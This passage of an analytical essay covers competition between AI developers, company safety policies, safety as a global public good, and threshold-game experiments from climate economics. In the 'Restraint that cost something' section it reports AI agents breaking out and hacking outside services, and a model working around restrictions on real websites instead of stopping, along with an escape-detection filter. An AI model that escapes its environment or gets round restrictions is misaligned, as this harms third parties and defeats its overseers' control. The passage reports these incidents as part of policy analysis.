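Developers as a group do better by being safe when 1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only if safe developers do better than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires 1/2 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

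If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads as they imitate each other. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that it is where a short race needs regulation. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that safe behaviour spreads without regulation. Below 33%, developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so a rule requiring safety would make them worse off.

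The dilemma zone contains both games from the payoff tables at the start. At a risk of 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone unsafe developer gets 0.6, more than the 0.5 it would get if both were safe. Once the risk exceeds about 67%, a lone unsafe developer gets less than 0.5, and the game becomes a coordination game. Imitation still leads to the unsafe outcome until the risk reaches 78%, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival gets nothing.

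In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe or conditional strategies can do well even at a risk of 60%. Han and colleagues find cases in which a regulator should encourage developers to take more risks, and their results still hold when one developer's setback also hurts its rivals. But they measure welfare by what the developers earn, which leaves out harm to people outside the race. If they counted that harm, safety would also be better for society at risks below 33%.

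Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy to the model, in which a player starts out unsafe and then copies the rival. The expanded model roughly matches how often players in each group of their experiment chose Unsafe. This supports the theory only modestly, because the model fits best when players switch strategies at random fairly often and higher payoffs only weakly influence which strategies spread.

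### Company policies that depend on rivals

Two leading AI companies have safety policies that take their competitors' actions into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

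Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected system raises the danger to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from one model, it matters less whether another model refuses. This argument doesn't depend on commercial pressure, although relaxing the rules in that situation would also help OpenAI compete.

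If two companies both followed a clause like OpenAI's, they could not keep driving each other to lower their safeguards indefinitely, because each would have to stay more careful than the other. But a third company with no such rule could lead both to lower their standards. The clause's condition about overall risk may not prevent this, since each company could decide that its own contribution to that risk was too small to matter. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to a careless rival, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguards.

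In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because it feared that careless rivals would take over if it stopped alone. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company changed the policy because of what its rivals might do in future.

Besides competition, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Under the old policy, concluding that a model was that dangerous could have forced the company to adopt very expensive measures or stop. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave Anthropic an incentive not to reach that conclusion, which could have made its risk assessments less honest.

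The old promise also had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 version made the main policy itself depend on what competitors do.

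Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. The second promise resembles the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' model, except that one secretive competitor could prevent the promise from applying.

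Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where most of the models predict the greatest danger. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included this wording in July. The company described the addition, which allows a pause but doesn't require one, as mostly a clarification.

These policies are fairly good evidence that companies consider rivals' behaviour when deciding what safety measures to promise. They are weaker evidence that competition caused the changes, because a company that wanted to save money for other reasons might also blame its competitors.

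### What spending figures can show

If competition is crowding out safety work, safety's share of a developer's resources should fall as the race gets closer, unless safety work is becoming cheaper. The published figures are not enough to test this. Anthropic's estimate that safety used 6% of its research and development compute covers only one week, so it cannot show a trend.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an overhead of 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, so this figure is not comparable to percentages of the company's total compute.

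Less information is available about testing time. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. Competition could explain this, but so could automated tests that do the same work faster. Staff numbers would also be hard to interpret, since a company can count a reliability engineer as either safety or product staff.

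Without good spending data, much of the case rests on what people close to the industry believe. Axios reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement citing "intense competitive pressure" as a reason no laboratory can slow down alone. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, showing them one another's reasoning. On average, the experts rated competition between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous AI capabilities. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks.

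The survey's definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so it covers events much smaller than human extinction. The experts thought that practical measures could bring the chance of a catastrophe from competition to 10% or less, which they did not think possible for dangerous capabilities or AI-enabled weapons. The survey records informed opinion, and the experts may have based their answers on the theories that the evidence is supposed to test.

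### Restraint that cost something

Developers sometimes slow down or give up capability despite the competition. The largest known case followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then checked each type of job before allowing it to resume.

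OpenAI's two-week pause in training applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Experts estimated that the compute for investigating the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI earned that much in a few hours at its 2026 revenue rate, so the delay was probably the greater sacrifice.

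OpenAI paused because of the break-out, but also because it had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its *Preparedness Framework*. Forlini writes that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at that level. If so, the pause was partly the result of a rule that OpenAI wrote before it knew how much following it would set the company back.

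Some of the new restraint is meant to be routine. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Frequent short stops like these could slow research even if the company never announces another pause.

However, OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act. Its agents had attacked other companies, which exposed it to lawsuits and damaged its reputation, and it could not be sure that they wouldn't do it again. It also kept working on customer products during the pause. This case is better evidence of how a developer reacts to an embarrassing accident than of how it treats a danger that has not yet caused one.

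In October 2026, Anthropic also responded to incidents. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes some tests less realistic and probably less useful, but it doesn't directly stop the company from training better models.

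Anthropic also introduced a filter that detects when models try to escape a test environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The filter should cost much less than a pause, and a company could keep it running during a close race.

The Chinese developer Moonshot accepted a weaker product when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept more than four fifths of the improvement over that model. Moonshot was behind the leading American companies, and some models of competition predict that developers in that position will take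 more risks. But few ordinary customers are likely to choose a model for its ability to attack computers, so Moonshot may have lost little business.

These cases refute the strongest version of the argument, that competition makes costly restraint impossible. Competition may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused without rivals. Companies also have more reason to announce a safety measure than to disclose that they skipped one, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are.

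### Evidence from other industries

Research on other industries can compare thousands of decisions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of competition from other causes. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first. Hill and Stein used characteristics known in advance to predict which proteins would be most important. Those proteins attracted more competition, and scientists finished work on them faster and produced lower-quality results.

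Important proteins might be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The pattern was weaker in this group, which suggests that the race was part of the cause. This is good evidence that people competing to be first will sacrifice quality that takes time. However, a poor description of a protein doesn't endanger the scientist, whereas an AI developer might not survive a catastrophe it caused.

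Vehicle emissions testing is closer to AI in who bears the harm, because drivers want their cars to pass and most of the pollution from a car that should have failed affects other people. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Facilities with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. This is a correlation, but the loss of customers supports the explanation that competition made inspectors lenient. An AI company that chose and paid its own safety auditor could put similar pressure on the auditor.

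Competition between English hospitals had the opposite effect. In 2006 the government gave patients more choice of hospital while fixing the price of each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared places where patients had many hospitals to choose from with places where they had few. After the reform, death rates fell more where there was more competition, and the cost of treatment did not rise. This is stronger causal evidence than the vehicle study because a national policy changed the amount of competition.

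An earlier reform in England had gone badly. During the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from health authorities and could negotiate prices. The authorities could easily see how long patients waited, but each hospital's death figures were not public. Hospitals neglected the less visible parts of care, and *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that competition shortened waiting times but raised death rates after heart attacks.

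The two reforms differed in other ways, but together they suggest that competition can improve safety when prices are fixed and buyers can recognise and benefit from better quality. AI developers compete on price as well as capability, and most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe goes to people who aren't their customers. Preventing catastrophes therefore looks more like emissions testing than like hospital care after 2006. Making a chatbot more reliable for its users may be closer to hospital care.

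### Why there is no causal proof for AI

To measure the effect of competition on AI safety, researchers would need to know what the same developers would have done with fewer or weaker rivals. There are only a few frontier developers, and all of them have faced stronger competition as their models became more capable. If a company changes its safeguards, the cause could be its rivals, a new model, better safety techniques or a recent accident. Comparing companies doesn't solve this, because each one responds to the others and none develops frontier AI without competition.

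The outcome is also hard to measure. Economists can count deaths in hospitals, but no AI catastrophe of the kind in question has happened, and a developer that takes a terrible risk may cause no harm. Researchers must therefore study indirect measures, such as testing time or compute used for safety. A developer can raise these figures without making its models safer, and one that lowers them by testing more efficiently may appear to care less about safety.

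A surprise release by a competitor could show more clearly whether competition shortens testing. Researchers could compare how long other developers had planned to test their next models with how long they tested them after the release. If developers repeatedly cut testing short after such releases but not at other times, that would be much stronger evidence than a policy document or an executive's explanation. This comparison would require companies to record their testing plans before they knew what their rivals would do, and to let outsiders see those records afterwards.

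## Which global public good is at stake

"AI safety" can refer to several different goods, some more public than others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists seven versions, ranging from technical safety to human control over important decisions. Four goods matter most in a race between developers: knowledge of how to make AI safe, AI systems that are safe, restraint by developers, and the absence of a catastrophe. One laboratory could supply the knowledge by itself but could not guarantee the absence of a catastrophe alone. An agreement that secures one of these goods may therefore do little to secure another.

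### Testing the four candidates

A good is public only if its supplier can't exclude anyone and one party's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Many goods meet only one of these conditions. Blomquist and colleagues give the examples of satellite networks, whose owners can refuse to connect people even though there is room for them, and ocean fish stocks, which are open to everyone but can run out.

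Any number of developers can use the same piece of safety knowledge without depleting it. However, whoever discovers it can keep it secret, at least for a while, so it becomes a public good only when it is published. The researchers and chips that produce the knowledge are never public goods, because while one company is using them, they aren't available to another.

The safety of AI systems is only partly a public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage AI training data, calls it a public good because people benefit from it without having to pay. This is true of bystanders. But customers also pay for models that don't delete files or invent facts, and developers can refuse to serve anyone who doesn't pay. Competition mostly supplies this excludable part of safety.

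Restraint lowers risk and allows more time for safety research, and nobody can be excluded from these benefits. The costs, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), fall mainly on those who slow development, limit how they deploy their systems or pay for emergency capacity. A free rider on most public goods, such as street lighting, only saves money, but a developer that keeps going while its rival slows down also gets a better chance of winning the rival's customers.

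Only the absence of a catastrophe clearly passes both tests, and only if the catastrophe would reach everyone. If an AI-assisted attack could shut down one country's power grid and no other's, preventing it would be a national public good.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how the shared loss affects a decision to deploy a risky system. Suppose that two countries are racing and the loser gets nothing. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that the leader's system is safe, I the cost of deploying it, and D the loss that a disaster would cause each country. A leader that counts only its own loss deploys the system when

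V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

Since the disaster would strike both countries, the right threshold for the two together uses 2D instead of D. If I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 10, the leader's threshold is 3.75 and the joint threshold is 6.25. A leader that values winning at 5 would deploy too soon, even though it takes its own possible ruin fully into account, because the two countries together could expect to lose. With ten equally exposed countries, the joint threshold would be 26.25.

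### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

The economist Scott Barrett argued that countries fail to supply global public goods for different reasons, so no single remedy works for all of them. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) explains the incentives, and his later book *Why Cooperate?* sorts the goods into five kinds. Grace (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, an essay for the research project AI Impacts, reproduces the scheme and applies it to AI. In outline, it is as follows:

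| Kind | Supply depends on | Example | Is shared financing needed? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The one best effort | Defence against asteroids | Only if countries supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Eradicating a disease | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Limiting climate change | Yes, with richer countries helping poorer ones | Yes |
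| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No | No, but enough countries must take part |

A single best effort is likely if one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost, since that country gains even if it pays for everything. Barrett's example is the polio vaccines, which an American charity funded for Americans and which the whole world now uses. If the cost is greater than any one country's benefit but less than all countries' combined benefit, countries have to share it, and they often don't. In 2000, the diseases of the world's poorest people made up 90% of the global disease burden but received 10% of research funds.

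Weakest-link goods can be hard to supply even when their benefits far exceed their cost. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than continuing to control it, and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. But the campaign barely succeeded, because every country had to eliminate the disease, some couldn't afford to, and voluntary contributions from the rest were meager.

With an aggregate effort, one country's contribution can lead others to do less. For instance, strict pollution rules in some countries may move dirty industries to others. Mutual restraint doesn't need a shared fund because there is nothing to buy, but as in the prisoner's dilemma, each country may prefer to stay free to act while all the others hold back. Coordination is the easiest of the five. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to reduce accidents, without any threat of penalties.

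### Where the AI goods belong

Grace's essay was an early attempt to apply this scheme to AI. It defines friendly AI as safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity, and considers a future in which governments control its development. Grace treats the technical problem of making it safe as a single best effort, and expects that some country would make a serious attempt if there were no race. The other main problem is that whoever controls the system might keep its benefits for one country or a group of political allies, and preventing that requires mutual restraint. Fear that a rival will capture the benefits could also start a race in which safety suffers.

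Companies led AI development in 2016, as they do now, and the essay acknowledged that its scenario, in which governments led, was different. It also recognised that solving the technical problem wouldn't determine how rivals behave. It proposed a norm like the taboo against using nuclear weapons, perhaps supported by a treaty that required safety measures and shared the benefits fairly.

The four candidates fit the scheme fairly well. Safety knowledge is a single-best-effort good, and slower development depends on mutual restraint. Safe systems are a weakest-link good for bystanders, who are protected only if every sufficiently dangerous system is safe. Agreeing on how to define an AI incident or report a test result is mostly a matter of coordination. The absence of a catastrophe has no fixed category, because it depends on all of the others and on how the danger is distributed among developers.

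### If one laboratory solves alignment and publishes

Suppose a laboratory finds a reliable way to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It has a reason to publish the method, because its own staff and investors would be safer if rivals used it, but keeping it secret might win customers by making the laboratory's product safer than others. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety research as a global public good could lead companies to do less of it, if they must share their discoveries while paying for them alone.

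Publishing the method would give everyone the knowledge, but not necessarily safe systems. Other developers would probably adopt the method if it cost nothing and took no time, but if it added two months to every training run, they would be as tempted to skip it as they are to skip other safety measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement on research, notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It concludes that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them.

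Polio went through the same two stages. A few scientists in one country supplied the vaccines, but eradication depends on every country where the virus survives. Half a century after the first vaccine, Barrett still described eradication as a hugely ambitious task.

### If one laboratory in ten is careless

Suppose nine laboratories each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, while a tenth has a 10% chance, and that these risks are independent. The overall risk is 10.8%. If the nine careful laboratories eliminated their risk, the overall risk would fall only to 10%. If the tenth became as careful as the others, it would fall to 1%. In this example, avoiding catastrophe is close to a weakest-link good because the overall risk depends mostly on the least careful laboratory.

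If all ten laboratories instead have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 9.6%, and any one of them could remove about a tenth of it by becoming completely safe. Avoiding catastrophe is then an aggregate-effort good, and each laboratory's care reduces the risk whatever the others do. This second case resembles Gan's model of three equally dangerous developers, in which one that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk.

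Where money and attention should go depends on which case is more realistic. In a weakest-link industry, making the most careful company even safer is worth almost nothing compared with setting minimum standards for the least careful one. Money can help a company that is careless because it lacks expertise or good tools, much as foreign aid helped poor countries eliminate smallpox. It helps much less when a company can afford to be careful but cares more about beating its competitors.

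The tenth laboratory's incentives also differ from those of the last country with smallpox. That country had a strong reason to eradicate the disease, because everyone, including its own citizens, could then stop vaccinating. By becoming careful, the tenth laboratory could remove most of the remaining danger, including the danger to itself, but staying careless while its nine rivals are cautious gives it its best chance of winning. It faces a coordination game if the danger outweighs the prize, and a prisoner's dilemma if the prize outweighs the danger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with classic failures of cooperation, leaves open which of these games describes AI. It treats climate change as a case where each party benefits from polluting whatever the others do, but suggests that restraint in AI may depend on assurance that others will also hold back,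 as in a coordination game.

Good intentions wouldn't fully remove the risk that comes from having many developers. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for a harmful action to become more likely as more well-meaning parties decide about it separately. If ten laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance of at least one release would be about 40%.

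### Methods that make AI both safer and more capable

A standard example of such a method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique that also improves performance. Publishing a technique like this helps every developer avoid some accidents, but also build more powerful systems. It may therefore increase the supply of safety knowledge while making a catastrophe more likely.

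Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement the "safety-capability paradox". For instance, research on what happens inside a model could help developers supervise it and also make it more powerful. Some safety measures can't work without advanced AI. Companies can exploit the confusion by presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, which critics call "safety-washing".

Some kinds of safety work are easier to separate from capability research than others. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can separate monitoring tools, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms fairly cleanly. They are more doubtful about alignment research and about methods that use AI to help people supervise other AI.

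Rival states also care about who gains more from sharing and what secrets they reveal. Bucknall and colleagues consider four areas of cooperation and judge that ways of verifying claims about AI systems and common protocols are easier than the other two. Confirming how much compute a training run used doesn't show anyone how to build a better model, and protocols mostly write down what all the parties already know. Shared infrastructure is riskier because the same computers can run safety experiments or train a weapon. Joint evaluations can be too sensitive to share even if they do nothing to advance AI, because they can reveal national secrets, such as what a government knows about biological weapons.

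A state that helps design a verification method could hide a flaw in it and later pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries stood to lose from an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Likewise, an AI safety method is a strong candidate for sharing if a rival's accident would hurt the country that shares it and the method would do little to help the rival win.

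### What the public good framing adds

Several groups had described AI in terms of global public goods before Blomquist and colleagues examined the idea. In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice and called on governments to recognise AI safety as a global public good. Their statement emphasised technical safety and preventing catastrophes. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that month, focused on scientific understanding. A Chinese report from July 2024 emphasised the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body included knowledge, standards and the capacity of poorer countries to develop AI.

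Blomquist and colleagues see several advantages in treating AI safety as a global public good. This framing explains why markets supply too little safety, which supports public investment. It gives governments a reason to cooperate that fits their national interest, and lets them borrow institutions from public health and climate policy. It also suggests that a great power might supply some safety without waiting for anyone else. Economists call such countries a privileged group, meaning that they gain enough from a good to pay for it whatever others do. For example, a state might impose strict standards on its companies to protect its own citizens, and the rest of the world would benefit too.

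This last argument is strongest for safety knowledge, because a single country can supply it. It is much weaker for restraint, since a country that holds back alone may lose the race. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that great powers acting separately could still encourage one another to race. They propose research into whether the framing leads governments and companies to act, but don't recommend it outright.

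Their most useful distinction is between a core good, such as clean air, and the tools that help to supply it, such as an agreement to cut emissions. A tool can be secret, expensive or scarce without making the core good any less public. On this view, safety knowledge, common standards and restraint are tools, and much of the disagreement between the earlier statements is about which tool matters most.

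### Does the label hide who causes the risk?

Most people and most governments cannot cause or prevent an AI catastrophe, but calling safety a global public good can suggest that everyone is responsible for it. Blomquist and colleagues consider it reasonable to hold the leading developers and states responsible, and warn that the language of global public goods could dilute that responsibility. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and corporations dominate the discussion of AI safety, and that the term "AI safety" can give exploitative and harmful AI "a veneer of safety".

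But who benefits from a good is a separate question from who should pay for it. Clean air benefits a whole city, and the city can still make a factory pay for its own filters. Economists also use the term "public bad" for harms that nobody can escape, such as pollution. The term draws attention to the polluter, and the idea of a hazard externality similarly draws attention to AI developers. Barrett's scheme supports this reply, since mutual restraint doesn't require the world to raise a common fund.

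This answers the worry about diluted responsibility better than it answers Deepak P.'s concern. Companies can still use the word "safety" in their advertising however carefully governments define the good, so outsiders would have to check what the companies do.

### Do states want the same thing?

The four statements from 2024 show that even people who favour cooperation disagree about what safety includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds a similar problem among researchers. Many would probably agree that the field covers any work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, but they often treat research on some of those harms as marginal or as not safety research at all. This affects which projects get priority and whose concerns institutions consider. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that disagreements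 about AI risk, fairness and who should pay often reflect different values, so better information won't necessarily settle them.

A narrower definition avoids some of this conflict. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) objects that Barrett stretches the concept of a global public good too far by including the protection of human rights. Barrett's reason for including it is that violations distress people elsewhere. If distress were the harm, hiding a massacre would provide the good just as well as preventing one, and probably at lower cost. Anomaly argues that the concept is most useful for outcomes that nearly everyone wants, whatever their moral views, and less useful for outcomes that are desirable according to a particular theory. Avoiding a worldwide catastrophe is an outcome that nearly everyone wants, but "beneficial AI" may not be, because governments disagree about what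 is beneficial.

A goal limited to avoiding catastrophe leaves out bias, surveillance and other harms that already affect people. Governments can do a lot about many of these with their own laws, so leaving them out of a global goal doesn't mean ignoring them. Agreeing on the goal also doesn't settle how much to sacrifice for it. A government that considers a rival's victory nearly as bad as a catastrophe may sincerely want to avoid both and still refuse to slow down.

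### Countries that do not build frontier AI

Many countries are more worried about being left without AI than about its developers moving too fast. They want it for health care, education and economic growth, and they may see safety rules as a way for rich countries to limit their access. Climate negotiations give them grounds for suspicion. Developing countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries, even though richer countries had caused most of the problem. Blomquist and colleagues also cite postcolonial critics, who argue that apparently neutral climate rules became a means of economic control. Promising that safe AI will eventually make everyone rich does little to reassure governments that have no say in how it develops.

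Limits on the most dangerous AI systems needn't restrict countries that aren't building them. A hospital in Kenya could go on using existing models while laboratories in California delayed the next one. Useful new systems would still arrive later, and poorer countries might lose the most from the delay. Those countries would also benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but that is no reason for them to have less say in the decision.

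Rich countries stood to gain more than poorer ones from protecting the ozone layer, and poorer countries had other priorities. Barrett describes how the 1990 amendments to the Montreal Protocol compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying, so that joining didn't leave them worse off. The climate convention adopted a related principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". In AI, compensation could include access to models or computing power. These are excludable, so the countries that control them can offer them in return for cooperation.

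Poorer countries may also matter more later. If dangerous systems become cheap enough to build or run anywhere, any country without basic monitoring could become the weakest link. Richer countries would then have a selfish reason to pay for that monitoring, as they had with smallpox.

### The most defensible wording

The global public good at stake is best described as *a low risk that any AI system, whoever builds it, causes a catastrophe that no country could escape*. "Low risk" is more accurate than "absence" because nobody can guarantee that a catastrophe won't happen. It also has a precedent, since Blomquist and colleagues list a low risk of world-scale war among the established global public goods. "Any AI system" includes one built by a careless laboratory when all the others are careful, and "whoever builds it" prevents safety from being defined as one country's victory. Because the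 good is limited to catastrophes that no country could escape, it passes both tests, and governments with very different values can want it.

The wording leaves out safety knowledge, safe products and restraint because the risk can stay high even when there is plenty of each. It also needs an accompanying statement that everyone benefits from the low risk, but the developers and states whose systems could cause the catastrophe have the main duty to keep it low.

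## How a shared goal must be stated to change behaviour

Any government or company could endorse the goal of keeping the risk of an inescapable AI catastrophe low and carry on as before. The goal doesn't specify what anyone should do, and a party that wants to help can't tell whether its own effort would make a difference. Economists who have studied this second problem in climate negotiations find that people cooperate much more readily to avoid a danger when they know exactly where it begins.

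### Why a known threshold changes the game

Suppose that each of five parties would lose 10 by holding back and 100 in a catastrophe, and that everyone knows the catastrophe will happen unless all five hold back. A party that expects the other four to hold back will do so too, because it would then lose 10 instead of 100. If it is sure that one of the others won't, it does better not to hold back, because it would lose the 10 without preventing the catastrophe. This is a coordination game, and cooperation doesn't take much trust, because holding back is worthwhile for a party that sees more than a 10% chance that all four others will do the same.

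Now suppose that nobody knows how much restraint is enough, and that each party's restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A party still loses 10 by holding back but now gains only 5, so it does better not to hold back, whatever the others do. If all five held back, the probability would fall by 25 points, and each would gain 25 for a loss of 10. The parties are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, although the loss from restraint and the harm from a catastrophe are the same as before.

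*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) models countries that can cut their emissions. Every cut reduces gradual warming a little, and the countries also avoid a catastrophe if their total cuts reach a threshold. When they know the threshold and the catastrophe is bad enough, each country is willing to do its share as long as the others do theirs. Uncertainty about the threshold usually removes this willingness, because each country's share then changes the odds of catastrophe only slightly.

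Uncertainty about the damage matters much less. If the catastrophe in the five-party example were equally likely to cause each party a loss of 50 or 150, a party that cared only about the average loss would still compare 10 with 100.

Knowing the threshold for a catastrophe is not always enough to make countries cooperate. In one of Barrett's examples, with 20 countries, prevention is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50. But a country is willing to do its share without enforcement only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 420.5. Between these two figures, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each party's share must also be necessary. If any four of the five parties in the first example could prevent the catastrophe, a party that trusted the other four could safely leave the work to them.

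### Tests with real money

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people would pay to avoid a shared loss at a known threshold. As Barrett describes it, ten groups of six students played for ten rounds without being able to talk. Each student started with €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each round. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each had a 90% chance of losing it all. If everyone contributed €2 every round, each student would keep €20, compared with an average of €4 if no one contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached €120.

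Barrett blames the failures mainly on the ban on communication, and later research supports this. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a similar game in which non-binding pledges made groups much more likely to succeed.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew. They put 400 German students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

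When students knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups bought enough. In each of the other two, one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20 but the group still needed 150 chips, all ten groups succeeded. When the number of chips needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, all 20 groups failed, whether or not they knew the size of the loss.

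The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold, a student who expected each of the others to buy 15 chips could spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. With the uncertain threshold, an expensive chip lowered the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. The chip cost the student €1 and was worth about €0.20 to that student and about €2 to the group.

Uncertainty also changed what students said to each other. Groups that knew the loss but not the threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77. Students told the researchers they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Ambitious public goals may similarly be a poor guide to what governments or companies will do when each hopes the others will act.

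Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. In theory, groups can cooperate if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip to its buyer. This is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Ten groups played with each range:

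| Chips needed | Width of the range | Groups that bought enough to be certain of avoiding the loss | Students who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which means they are not independent confirmation. The middle rows are new and agree with the theory. The six groups in the second row that didn't buy enough to be certain of avoiding the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it.

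Better information can also help partway through, although the evidence for this is weaker. Hurlstone and colleagues had 40 groups of six play a version of Milinski's game. In some groups, players at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and halfway through they learned that it was in a narrower range. The researchers then counted how many groups had contributed at least $120, the average threshold:

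- Nine of ten groups did so when they knew from the start that the threshold was $120.
- Three of ten did so when they never learned more than the original range.
- Four of ten did so after learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156.
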